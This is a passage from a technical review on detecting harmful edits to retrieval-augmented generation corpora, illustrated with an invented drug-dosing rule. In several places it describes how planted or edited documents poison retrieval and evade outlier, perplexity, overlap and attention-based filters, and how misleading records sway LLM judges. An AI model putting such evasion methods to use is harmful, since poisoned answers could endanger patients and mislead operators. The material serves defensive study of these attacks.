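This squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which clean documents vary little. The researchers adjust Σ because the raw estimate is unstable when embeddings have many dimensions. The filter flags a document if its score is higher than that of 95% of the clean ones. Each inserted document consisted of a question followed by planted text, and the filter caught nearly all of them. By design, it also flags about 5% of clean documents, or 5,000 in a corpus of 100,000.

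The embedding of an edited dosing rule stays close to those of other dosing rules, so it is unlikely to become an outlier. If the clean embeddings had a total variance of 1, divided evenly over 1,000 dimensions, their outlier scores would average about 1,000 and vary by about 45. Moving a chunk by 0.1 would add about 10 to its score on average, and moving it by 0.005 would add about 0.03. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than others, so an edit in a direction with little variation would raise the score more, but most edited chunks would probably still look normal.

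Outlier filters can be weak even against inserted documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested four detectors on two collections and scored them by F1, which combines the share of planted documents found with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

| Warning sign | Wikipedia articles | Questions and answers on security |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the corpus mean | 0.182 | 0.014 |
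| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Unusual pairs of documents retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieved mostly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

The planted documents were about ways around security controls, so their vocabulary stood out in an encyclopedia but not on a security forum. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" introduces no rare word, and the document still answers the same questions, so none of the four signs would change much. An edited document may also already lie near the centre of a dense cluster, where *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that outlier filters are weaker against planted items.

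These checks can also miss tampering with the vectors themselves. In a 2026 study, small rotations of stored vectors evaded distribution tests with every model and corpus tried.

Some filters look for documents that match a query too closely. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one, FilterRAG, as relying on excessive overlap between planted passages and the query. Mohanty and colleagues' screen uses this signal and two others. Changing only the formatting of the planted documents lowered their suspicion score from 0.5 to 0, and all 500 passed. A legitimate document that has been edited probably never had the formatting that raised the score, and editing it hardly changes how closely it matches queries.

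### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens a probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. According to *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), they catch text that an optimisation program has assembled token by token, but fail on planted text that reads naturally. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.12 for fluent planted documents on two datasets, which means the planted text usually had lower perplexity than the real text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that reversing the filter to flag low perplexity would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages in financial text.

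A small edit has little effect on a chunk's perplexity because perplexity, like an embedding, averages over the whole chunk. Suppose an edit replaces a token with a probability of 10% with one of 0.1%. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, the perplexity of a 200-token chunk rises by 2.3%, for example from 29.0 to 29.7. That rise is small compared with the variation among clean passages, which had a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 in one of the datasets in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*.

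*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) divides each text in two and looks for an unusual difference in perplexity between the parts. The same edit is then averaged over half as much text, so it would raise the perplexity of one part by 4.7%, still far less than ordinary variation.

The closest evidence on edited documents comes from *Someone Hid It* (2026), which altered individual documents in collections of about 50,000. Every altered document had a higher perplexity than its original, but none exceeded the highest perplexity in the unaltered collection, and most stayed below the hundredth highest. As with embeddings, comparing a document with its earlier version reveals changes that comparing it with the whole collection misses.

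Those alterations were meant to interfere with retrieval, so changing a dose might have a different effect. Some harmful edits should even lower perplexity. When a parser replaces a rare drug name with a more common word, the language model will probably assign the text a higher probability.

### Attention in the answering model

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for retrieved passages that have too much influence on an answer. As a language model writes, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which roughly indicates how much the model draws on that token. The filter adds up the weights each passage receives while the model writes the answer, then divides by the total for all passages. If the shares are very unequal, it removes the passage with the largest share and checks again, up to a set limit.

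When the method was given two sets of retrieved passages, one of them with a planted passage, it picked the corrupted set 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers only attacks that had fooled an unprotected system. Filtering often worked. In one test on Llama 2, it cut the success rate of planted instructions from 88.2% to between 1.6% and 5%, depending on the settings. On clean passages, the filter lowered accuracy by 4 to 6% on average.

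The method assumes that an attacker can add passages but can't change existing ones, and that at least two sound passages support the right answer. But a hospital's dosing rule may be the only passage that gives the dose. That passage would attract most of the attention whether the dose was 5 mg or 50 mg, so the filter might remove the correct version as readily as the edited one.

If someone has edited the dose in only one of two overlapping chunks, the system may retrieve both versions. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can't tell which of two conflicting passages is right without outside evidence. It has a better chance of identifying the error when several other passages give the correct dose and the model still answers with the wrong one, though they didn't test it on edited passages.

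## What do hashes and text comparison reveal when a trusted copy exists?

With a trusted copy, an operator can check a document exactly instead of estimating how far its embedding has moved. Comparing hashes shows whether the text has changed, and comparing the texts word by word shows what changed. One altered digit in a 200-word chunk is as easy to detect as a completely new chunk. But both methods also report every harmless change, and filtering those out can hide harmful changes too.

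### Hashing each stage

Storing separate hashes of the source file, the parsed text and every chunk helps the operator locate a fault. If the source file still matches its hash but a fresh parse doesn't, the parser's output has changed, perhaps after a software update. If the parsed text matches but a stored chunk doesn't, somebody has probably altered the chunk in the database.

A matching hash proves only that the text has not changed since the operator hashed it. If the parser misread "5 mg" as "50 mg" before that, the wrong dose will pass every later check. The hashes also need protection, for instance by a signature, because anyone who can rewrite both a chunk and its hash can hide the edit.

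### Normalising text, and what that can hide

Two texts can look identical on screen and still have different hashes. For example, a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and two parsers may output different versions. Programs therefore normalise text before hashing it, converting equivalent versions to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines standard ways to do this. Two of them, NFC and NFD, each convert both versions of "é" to the same bytes, and the Consortium recommends NFC for general text.

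Two looser forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge characters that differ in more than their encoding, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5. The Consortium warns that these forms lose information and suit restricted uses such as identifiers. Many programs go further and strip spaces, punctuation or unusual characters. The table gives invented examples of changes that each step can hide.

| Step | Harmless difference it removes | Different texts that become the same |
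|---|---|---|
| Apply NFKC | "ﬁ" stored as one joined character | "10⁵ cells" and "105 cells" |
| Drop characters outside the basic English set | Curly quotation marks, invisible characters | "−5 °C" and "5 °C" |
| Delete punctuation | An added comma | "5.0 mg" and "50 mg" |
| Collapse white space | Line breaks, double spaces | A dose in the children's column and the same dose in the adults' column |
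| Merge look-alike characters | A Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a" | "10 mg" and a misread "1O mg", with a letter O |
| Remove page furniture | Menus, page numbers | A guideline with and without a "withdrawn" banner |

The minus sign disappears because basic English character sets don't include the typographic minus, which is a different character from the keyboard hyphen. The table column disappears because many files separate columns with tabs and represent an empty cell with nothing between two tabs. If "quorbine" has a dose of 50 in one of two columns and the other is empty, a program that replaces every run of tabs with one space and trims the end will produce "quorbine 50" whichever column the dose was in.

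It is better to report look-alike and invisible characters than to repair them silently. Even NFKC normalisation keeps a Cyrillic "а" distinct from a Latin "a", so substituting one for the other still changes the hash of the normalised text. An odd character in the middle of an English word is a reason to look at the document, but some invisible characters are part of normal spelling in Persian and several Indian languages.

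Page furniture, such as navigation bars, is the hardest to remove reliably because it has no fixed form. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research network that tracks changes to US federal web pages, uses the tool behind Firefox's reader view for part of this work. EDGI's *Web Monitoring Task Sheets* notes that the tool has some issues and that a replacement is only partly built. Removing furniture can also hide changes that matter. *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) counts the removal of links from a page's navigation bar as an important change, and a monitor that discarded the bar would miss it.

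An operator can avoid most of these problems by storing two hashes, one of the exact text and one of the normalised text. If only the exact hash changes, the edit is probably cosmetic, and a reviewer can check a sample of these edits. Storing both hashes keeps a lost minus sign detectable and uses 32 more bytes per chunk.

### Checking one chunk among 100,000

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many chunks into one. With four chunks, a program first hashes each chunk to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and finally does the same with the two results:

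$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. As *VeriX-Anon* (2026) explains, a change to any leaf (a hash at the bottom of the tree) changes every hash between it and the root. The root therefore works as a fingerprint of the whole collection.

Suppose a checker has only the root and wants to verify chunk 3. The database supplies the chunk along with h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the chunk to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the root. If the chunk has changed, the two won't match, and in practice nobody can find false values of h₄ and h₁₂ that would make them match.

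Checking one chunk in a collection of four takes two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the collection adds one more. Since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, checking one chunk in a collection of 100,000 takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. A system that retrieves five chunks for a question could check them all with at most 85 supplied hashes before the language model reads any of the text.

Checking the entire collection takes longer because the program must rehash every chunk and rebuild the tree, which takes about 200,000 hashes in this example. A tree has little advantage here over a plain list of 100,000 chunk hashes, which takes up only 3.2 MB and identifies the altered chunks directly. A tree is more useful when the checker is someone outside the organisation, or a separate program that should trust as little stored data as possible.

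The same structure can protect a history of edits. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies consistency proofs for public logs of website certificates. These proofs show that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one. An operator who kept a similar log of document versions could detect whether somebody had removed the record of an edit.

### An alarm that names the row and column

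A hash of a whole file doesn't show where the file changed, and a hash of each chunk narrows the location only to a few hundred words. For tables, a Merkle tree that follows the file's structure can locate a change more precisely. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, hash every cell together with its column name and row number, so the value 42 in row 3 of the column "amount" is hashed as "col:amount:3:42". Each column has its own Merkle tree, and another tree joins the columns under a single root.

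If the root of a received file is wrong, the program builds the same tree from an authentic copy and compares the two to locate the change, for example at "column label, row 412". Without an authentic copy, it can detect the change but can't locate it. The researchers suggest that the owner could publish the column hashes along with the root, which would be enough to identify the altered column.

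The researchers tested the scheme on small artificial tables with 50 rows. For each table size, they ran eight trials, altering one random cell in each. The program identified the right cell every time. The researchers acknowledge that the design guaranteed this result, because each cell has its own hash. The trials therefore only confirm that the software works. Building the tree took 4 to 30 times as long as hashing the table row by row, and the ratio grew with the number of columns. For the largest table, which had 8,000 cells, building the tree took just under a second. At the same rate, a table with a million cells would take about two minutes.

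Edits that move cells produce much less precise alarms. When the researchers inserted one row into a 20-row table, the program flagged between 12 and 16 rows in each column, because every later row had a new number. When they renamed a column, the program flagged every cell in it. It would have done the same for the US health datasets in which publishers changed "gender" to "sex". Those flags would have identified the column, but they would not have shown whether anyone had also altered the numbers, which was the question Euronews raised. A reviewer would have to compare the values to answer it.

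The scheme handles tables and one format for AI models. It processes plain text line by line, so a change in a long paragraph stored as a single line is still hard to find.

### Comparing two texts word by word

Programs that compare texts usually look for the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Words outside that series count as removed if they are in the old text and added if they are in the new one.

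To find it, let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. L is zero if either i or j is zero. Otherwise,

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if word } i \text{ and word } j \text{ are the same} \\ \max\{L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

The program fills in a grid of these values from the beginning of both texts, then works back from the last entry to recover the words. The table shows the result for the 26-word dosing passage and for the edits described earlier. The comparison ignores capitalization and punctuation at the ends of words.

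| Edit | Removed | Added | Words kept in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "5" | "50" | 25 |
| Negation | "Do not" | nothing | 24 |
| Strength of obligation | "must" | "should" | 25 |
| Entity | "kidney" | "liver" | 25 |
| Order or role | "quorbine" and, later, "zelphate" | "zelphate" and, later, "quorbine" | 24 |
| Deleted condition | "with normal blood pressure" | nothing | 22 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 21 words | 18 words | 5 |

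The comparison shows all six harmful edits, including the swapped drugs, which the Jaccard index missed. Each of these edits takes a few seconds to read. The paraphrase takes longest to check because it has 39 added or removed words. Since the number of changed words doesn't reliably indicate harm, the monitor should keep the list of differences and pass it to a person or a program that can judge whether the differences matter.

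The paraphrase matches poorly partly because it reverses the order of the two sentences. A longest common subsequence keeps words in order, so a comparison based on it treats a moved sentence as one deletion and one insertion. A program can avoid this by pairing each old sentence with the new sentence most like it, then comparing the words within each pair. In the dosing example, this raises the number of matched words from five to seven, which is still few because the paraphrase replaces most of the wording. The gain is much larger when somebody moves a sentence without rewriting it. The monitor should still report the move, since "Do not do this in children" means something different after a different instruction.

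Comparing whole sentences also saves time. A word-by-word grid for two 200-word chunks has about 40,000 entries, but for two versions of a 100,000-word manual it would have about 10 billion. Comparison tools therefore often match whole lines or sentences first and compare individual words only where those differ.

### When an insertion shifts every later chunk

Ali and Cassioli's problem with inserted rows also affects text split into fixed-length chunks. With OpenAI's default settings, a new 800-token chunk starts every 400 tokens, so a 40,000-token manual produces about 100 chunks. If an editor adds a 20-token sentence on the first page, the boundaries of almost every later chunk move 20 tokens earlier in the old text, and nearly all the chunk hashes change. Searching the whole new list for each old hash doesn't help, because almost none of the old chunks remain unchanged.

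The simplest solution is to compare the full parsed texts and then work out which chunks contain the differences. This requires the old text or hashes of its sentences, since chunk hashes alone aren't enough.

A program can also let the content determine chunk boundaries. It can start a new chunk at each heading or paragraph, or wherever a hash of the last few words is divisible by 200, which happens about once every 200 words. An inserted sentence then changes the chunk that contains it and perhaps a neighbour, but later boundaries stay at the same words.

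Chunks also need identifiers that stay the same when a document is edited. Otherwise, a monitor may compare a dosing rule with the paragraph that used to follow it. "Chunk 37" may refer to a different passage after an edit, but an identifier made from the document's name and section heading usually won't. If headings change too, the system can give each passage a permanent identifier when it first appears and assign it to the closest match in each new version.

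### Near-duplicate fingerprints

A program needs a faster method than full text comparison to find the closest match in a large collection. Search engines have the same problem with copied web pages, and they use fingerprints that stay similar when the text does. These fingerprints are often built from shingles, which are runs of consecutive words. A 200-word chunk has 196 five-word shingles, one starting at each word from 1 to 196.

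Changing one word in the middle of the chunk changes the five shingles that contain it. The other 191 stay the same, and the two versions together have 191 + 5 + 5 = 201 distinct shingles if none repeats. Their Jaccard index is therefore 191/201, or 0.95.

MinHash estimates this index without storing all the shingles. A program applies a hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps only the smallest result. Across the two versions of the chunk, each of the 201 shingles is equally likely to produce the smallest result. The two versions have the same minimum exactly when that shingle is one of the 191 they share, so the probability of a match is 0.95. If the program repeats this with 128 different hash functions, the fraction of matches will usually be within about 0.02 of the true index.

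SimHash reduces a text to a short fingerprint, often 64 bits long. It hashes each shingle, or run of consecutive words, to 64 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the more common value at that position among the shingles. Changing one word in 200 changes about four or five of the 64 bits on average. The share of bits that differ between two fingerprints estimates the angle between the texts' shingle counts, so SimHash is a compressed form of cosine similarity that uses runs of words instead of learned features.

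Like embeddings, both fingerprints are weak measures of how harmful a change is. Changing "must" to "should" in the middle of the chunk gives an index of 0.95, the same as replacing "begin" with "start". In the dosing passage, changing 5 to 50 gives an index of 0.63, while the harmless paraphrase scores 0 because it shares no five-word run with the original.

*MerkleSpeech* (2026) combines these tolerant fingerprints of recorded speech with a Merkle tree. It hashes a fingerprint of how each stretch of audio sounds, because hashes of the file itself are fragile. For text, normalisation is a safer way to get that tolerance, since a fingerprint that ignores small differences might stay the same after a one-word edit.

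The list of differing shingles doesn't have this weakness. For the altered dose, it contains the five shingles from "blood pressure must take 5" to "5 mg of quorbine once", and the same five with "50" in place of "5", so anyone reading it can see what changed. If the operator has kept only hashes of the old shingles, at perhaps 8 bytes each, the monitor can still locate the edit by marking the shingles that were absent before, but it can't recover the old dose.

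### Tracking changes to federal web pages

EDGI monitors web pages with software called Scanner, which compares a page's code on two dates and identifies changes to the code, the visible text and the links, according to EDGI's *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page*. People then review the results. The public can also use the comparison software, which the Internet Archive built into the Wayback Machine in 2019 as a feature called "Changes", according to Paz and Gehrke's *How EDGI's Website Monitoring Team Uses an Open Source Tool*.

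From January 20, 2025, the team tracked 4,429 federal pages, capturing each one every other weekday. In six months, Pacenza and colleagues recorded 879 important changes on 639 pages, or roughly one for every 330 captures. EDGI chose many of these pages because it expected them to change, so the rate may not apply to an ordinary document collection. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports 632 important changes in the first 100 days, compared with 371 in the same period of 2017, when EDGI was watching more than 25,000 pages. EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts over 900 changes on more than 5,000 pages for the year.

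Most changes the software finds are trivial, but there seems to be no published figure for the proportion. EDGI's *Web Monitoring Project* (2017) states only that the majority are irrelevant and that reviewing them takes a lot of manual labour. A page with a visitor counter, for example, changes every time somebody opens it. Chadha, in *Identifying and Prioritizing Important Website Changes*, describes analysts reviewing hundreds of changes a week and filters meant to remove the insignificant ones. EDGI's team also tried to sort changes automatically. According to Paz, in *Making a public dataset*, it spent a year and a half using a classification scheme designed for machine learning, then dropped it in 2018 because the data were too complex for a collection of that size. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this failure is weak evidence of what a program could do today.

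EDGI also ranks changes so that people can look at the most promising ones first. Its criteria include which part of the page changed and how many words were added or removed (EDGI, 2020). The Wayback Machine's calendar similarly uses darker shading for versions that differ more, and Paz and Gehrke suggest trying the darker dates first. Ranking by the amount of change is sensible for finding deleted sections, but it puts one-word edits near the bottom of the list. In one of EDGI's own examples of a meaningful change, a website systematically replaced "impact" with the weaker word "effect".

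The time between captures also matters. Paz points out that when two versions are far apart, several edits look like one, and the comparison can miss a change that somebody later reversed. EDGI therefore tried to compare versions captured no more than three months apart. An operator who controls the corpus can avoid the problem by saving every version.

Reading changes one page at a time also makes it hard to see a pattern across a collection. In *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021) found that page-by-page analysis didn't give them a comprehensive view, so they counted key terms on pages that had archived copies from both 2016 and 2020. They estimated that use of "climate change" had fallen by 38%. Researchers have to choose the terms for such a count in advance, but a word-by-word comparison lists every replacement.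 A monitor could group identical replacements and show reviewers the most frequent ones first. The 106 health datasets in which "sex" replaced "gender" would then appear as one group instead of 106 scattered edits.

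## How can meaning-changing edits be told apart from harmless ones?

Once a monitor has a word-by-word list of differences, a person or program has to decide which of them matter. A program can use hand-written rules, a classifier trained on labelled edits, or a language model that compares both versions. Each method can work well on the kinds of edits it was developed for, but often works less well on others. When harmful edits are rare, even a fairly accurate method produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

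### Rules for each kind of edit

The table gives a simple rule for each kind of harmful edit in the dosing passage, and an example that the rule would misclassify.

| Kind of edit | Rule | In the dosing passage | A mistake it would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number or unit | Convert quantities to common units and compare them | 5 mg against 50 mg | Flags a corrected page number |
| Negation | Compare which phrases are negated | "Do not" disappears | Misses "safe" becoming "unsafe" |
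| Strength of obligation | Rank "must", "should" and "may" and report any change of rank | "must" to "should" | Confuses "may" with the month |
| Entity | Look up names and report replacements that aren't synonyms | "kidney" to "liver" | Misses a drug too new for the dictionary |
| Order or role | Report names that change places | The two drugs swap | Flags a reordered list |
| Deleted condition | Report deleted phrases that begin with "with", "if" or "unless" | "with normal blood pressure" | Flags the loss of a redundant phrase |

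The harmless paraphrase would pass most of these rules if their word lists were good enough. Two hours is 120 minutes, "has to" is as strong as "must", and "renal failure" is a synonym of "kidney failure". But the last rule would report the blood pressure condition as missing unless its dictionary contained "normotensive", and the number rule might treat "one" in "one 5 mg dose" as a new quantity.

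None of the six rules would detect a change from "before" to "after". A program that passes every edit its rules don't cover would therefore let a dangerous edit through. It is safer to pass only changes on a short list of harmless ones, such as a switch from British to American spelling, and send the rest to another check.

Some changes that look mechanical also need judgement. *WikiSTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels edits to scientific Wikipedia articles. According to the paper, a rule that finds new links by their square brackets would also count old links that an editor had only reformatted.

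For more than two decades, medical software has used rules to detect negation. NegEx, an algorithm from 2001, checks whether a sentence in a patient record describes a finding as absent. NegEx uses three lists of phrases, according to *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*. Phrases on the first list, such as "no signs of", negate what follows them, and phrases on the second, such as "unlikely", negate what precedes them. The third list contains phrases that resemble negations but aren't, such as "not only". In "Extremities showed no cyanoses", NegEx marks cyanoses (bluish skin) as absent.

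*Automation of a problem list using natural language processing* reports that the original version recognised 94.5% of negated findings but also marked 22% of the others as negated. *BioN∅T* reports that a later version with 272 rules had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 93.3%. The first evaluation, described in *Negation's Not Solved*, used 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries at one medical center, so results may be worse on other kinds of text.

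A monitor can run NegEx on the old and new versions of a document and report only the phrases whose negation status changed. This tolerates some mistakes, because NegEx will often misclassify a phrase the same way in both versions. For example, a simple implementation might wrongly mark kidney failure as absent in "Do not give quorbine to patients with kidney failure". Deleting "Do not" would still change that label and raise an alarm.

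### Classifiers trained on real edits

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of change. The 2021 work by Schuster and colleagues is a good starting point because it used real revisions. Annotators examined 304,671 revised Wikipedia sentences and found that 107,056 (35%) changed a fact. A classifier had first picked these sentences from about 200 million revisions because they looked factual, so the share among ordinary edits is probably much lower.

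The researchers then tested several ways of flagging factual revisions automatically. The neural model in the table is ALBERT, a small language model.

| Method | Trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit (edit distance) | Only the cut-off was tuned | 0.713 |
| ALBERT, full sentences | Artificial word swaps | 0.722 |
| Averaged word vectors of the changed words | Wikipedia revisions | 0.799 |
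| ALBERT, changed words only | Wikipedia revisions | 0.899 |
| ALBERT, full sentences | Wikipedia revisions | 0.920 |

The first row is based on the assumption that larger edits are more likely to change a fact. This wasn't true in Frias's audit, but it was somewhat true on Wikipedia, probably because many harmless edits there are small grammatical corrections.

The word-swap model had an F1 score of 93.4 on test sentences altered in the same way as its training data, but on real revisions it was barely better than measuring the size of the edit. Schuster and colleagues suspect that scrambling names in a sentence produces changes unlike those Wikipedia's editors make. Training and testing a detector only on artificial edits would give a very misleading picture of how well it works on real ones.

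The changed words held most of the useful information, since adding the rest of the sentence raised the AUROC by only about 0.02. Context matters more for some edits, such as one that swaps the drugs in the dosing passage, because a model that sees only their names can't tell that one has to come before the other. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia data would probably recognise the altered dose, since changes to quantities were common there. It might do worse on "must" becoming "should", which is less typical of an encyclopedia.

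Wikipedia and its sister projects also use classifiers against vandalism. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Wikidata, a public database of facts that receives about 10 edits a second. Vandalism there can reach other products. In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song, because somebody had changed the Wikidata entry.

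Their system converts each change into text and scores it with a multilingual language model. A second model combines this score with information about the editor, such as the age of the account. The system's AUROC was 0.924 on later edits, where reverted edits counted as vandalism. It was 0.932 on 755 edits labelled by an experienced editor. Engineers began hosting the model on Wikimedia's servers in November 2025, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a page from the organisation's task tracker, records an average response time of 0.57 seconds.

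These scores don't show how well the model would detect meaning changes, because it predicts whether people will undo an edit, and people usually keep a correction even though it changes the meaning. Information about the editor is also less useful when a parser misreads a page or a trusted employee makes a typing mistake. But a version that used only the content of the edit did about as well as one that used only information about the editor and revision, so the approach doesn't depend entirely on spotting suspicious accounts.

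### Why a contradiction detector preferred the false copies

A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, may not reliably tell harmful edits from harmless ones. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested one on updates to a small offline retrieval system. The screen compared new text with the nearest existing sentences and used the probability of a contradiction as its warning signal. On updates that silently changed a fact, the AUROC was 0.18, which means the harmful updates usually got lower contradiction scores than the harmless ones.

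They attribute this to a known bias in NLI models towards predicting entailment when two texts share words. Suppose the dose of quorbine is 5 mg in the corpus and 50 mg in an update, in otherwise identical sentences. Nearly every word matches, so the model classifies the new text as supported by the old one. A harmless update with different wording probably gets a higher contradiction score than this one, which would explain why the AUROC was so far below 0.5.

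The researchers also tried a signal that looks for near-duplicates of existing text with a small edit. It scored 0.998, almost perfect, because the harmful updates in the test were near-copies. This fits with the NLI failure, since both methods relied on shared wording, which NLI took as a sign that an edit was harmless and this signal took as a sign that it was harmful. The signal fails on full paraphrases, so it would miss a changed dose if the sentence were rewritten too, and it would presumably flag a corrected spelling mistake.

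Better training data can reduce this weakness in NLI models. Schuster and colleagues tested a small model on pairs of nearly identical passages, only one of which supported a given claim. The model changed its verdict between the two passages in 56% of cases after training on an ordinary fact-checking dataset, and in 86% when its training also included such pairs. The model that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used was also small, so their result is weak evidence about larger models or ones with better training data.

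They conclude that checking edits for changes in meaning provides at best a secondary signal, and their main defense is to require several editors to sign changes to existing content.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare two versions without special training. For example, an operator could give it the old and new dosing instructions and ask for a claim that only one of them supports. If "must" has become "should", a good answer would be "The dose is compulsory". Asking for a claim applies the definition of a meaning change directly and gives a reviewer something to check. Schuster and colleagues had already trained a model to write such claims from Wikipedia revisions in 2021. Crowd workers judged that the new sentence supported 74% of the model's claims and 76% of those written by people.

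Recent models classify edits fairly well, but not as well as people. Ehrlich and colleagues gave seven models 1,387 edited sections of scientific Wikipedia articles and asked which of ten kinds of scientific change each edit made, if any. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 score of 0.82 and GPT-5-mini 0.83, compared with 0.91 for agreement between human annotators. For added or changed quantities, GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 and people 0.95.

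GPT-5.4 missed about 8% of scientific edits and gave a scientific label to 13% of the others, judging from its precision and recall on non-scientific edits. These results are better than the 2021 classifier's, but the tasks differ, and a harmless edit, such as a new link, can count as "scientific". Prompting the model to decide first whether an edit was scientific, and warning it about common mistakes, raised its score from 0.69 to 0.82. Adding worked examples lowered it to 0.78.

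Judges can be too lenient about small changes, especially when the surrounding text has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one edit in each of 80 passages, such as changing "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the original meaning. In the first condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the second, a language model reworded the rest but kept the edited sentence word for word. The third used the same rewrites but told the judges to check each claim, negation, qualification and frequency. The table shows how often the judges wrongly approved the passage.

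| Judge | Only the edit | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Sometimes a judge detected the edit and approved it anyway. DeepSeek described one change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of the changed frequency. The instructions evidently have to specify how small a change counts.

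It is less clear how many harmless rewrites the checklist would reject, because the only harmless passages in the test differed from the original by just a heading. GLM still rejected 8 of 77. The rewriting model had also made other changes in 20 of 24 passages that Kaliutau's assistant reviewed, which gave the judges more reasons to reject them. None of the four judges was among the strongest models available, so stronger ones may be less lenient.

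*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b was similarly lenient, accepting 58 to 68% of planted edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. Requiring Qwen3-32B to approve the edits as well reduced this to at most 18%, but the two models together also rejected half of the edits that humans had labeled correct.

#### Deletions need a marker

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on notes from medical consultations. Each flawed note was paired with a correct version, and the test measured how often the judge gave the flawed one a lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the judges did so in 79 to 94% of cases when the note contained something added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when a fact was missing.

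The judges in that test saw a transcript of the consultation but no earlier version of the note. Having both versions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both an original and a shortened text and asked what was missing. Fox and colleagues report that scores were on average 56.9% lower than for insertions, where models reached an F1 of 86.2 to 99.5%. This may be because models have nothing to attend to where text has been removed. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped.

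A monitor with a trusted copy can add these placeholders automatically, because comparing the texts shows exactly what was removed. The judge could then receive "Adults [removed: with normal blood pressure] must take 5 mg" instead of two complete passages, and assess the deleted words without first having to detect the omission.

When a document has been rewritten so thoroughly that the differences are hard to align, another option is to list the facts in the old version and check each one against the new version. Fox and colleagues found that this only partly helped with their notes. Doing everything in one request detected 36.9% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, while checking the facts separately detected 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

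#### Labels can mislead a judge

Many systems store a short description with each edit, such as "grammar only". Showing this description to the judge is risky because it may be wrong. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

A misleading description may also make a judge miss what it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to find answers that cited an outdated technical standard. Given just the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24. When the prompt also included an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught one. The number caught fell from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5 and from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Warning these three models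 that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches, but it came with some false alarms.

Their test concerned outdated citations, so it isn't direct evidence about edit descriptions. But it suggests that a judge should give its verdict on the two texts before seeing the editor's description or the result of an earlier check.

### Twenty harmful edits among 10,000

Suppose a corpus receives 10,000 edits in a year, 20 of them harmful. A detector catches 84% of the harmful edits and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. These assumed rates roughly fit the best 2021 classifier, whose recall averaged 84.5% across factual and non-factual revisions.

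The detector catches about 17 of the 20 harmful edits (0.84 × 20 = 16.8). It also raises about 1,500 false alarms (0.15 × 9,980 = 1,497). The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{16.8}{16.8 + 1{,}497} \approx 0.011$$

or about one in 90. To bring this up to one in two, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to 0.17% without the detector missing any more harmful edits.

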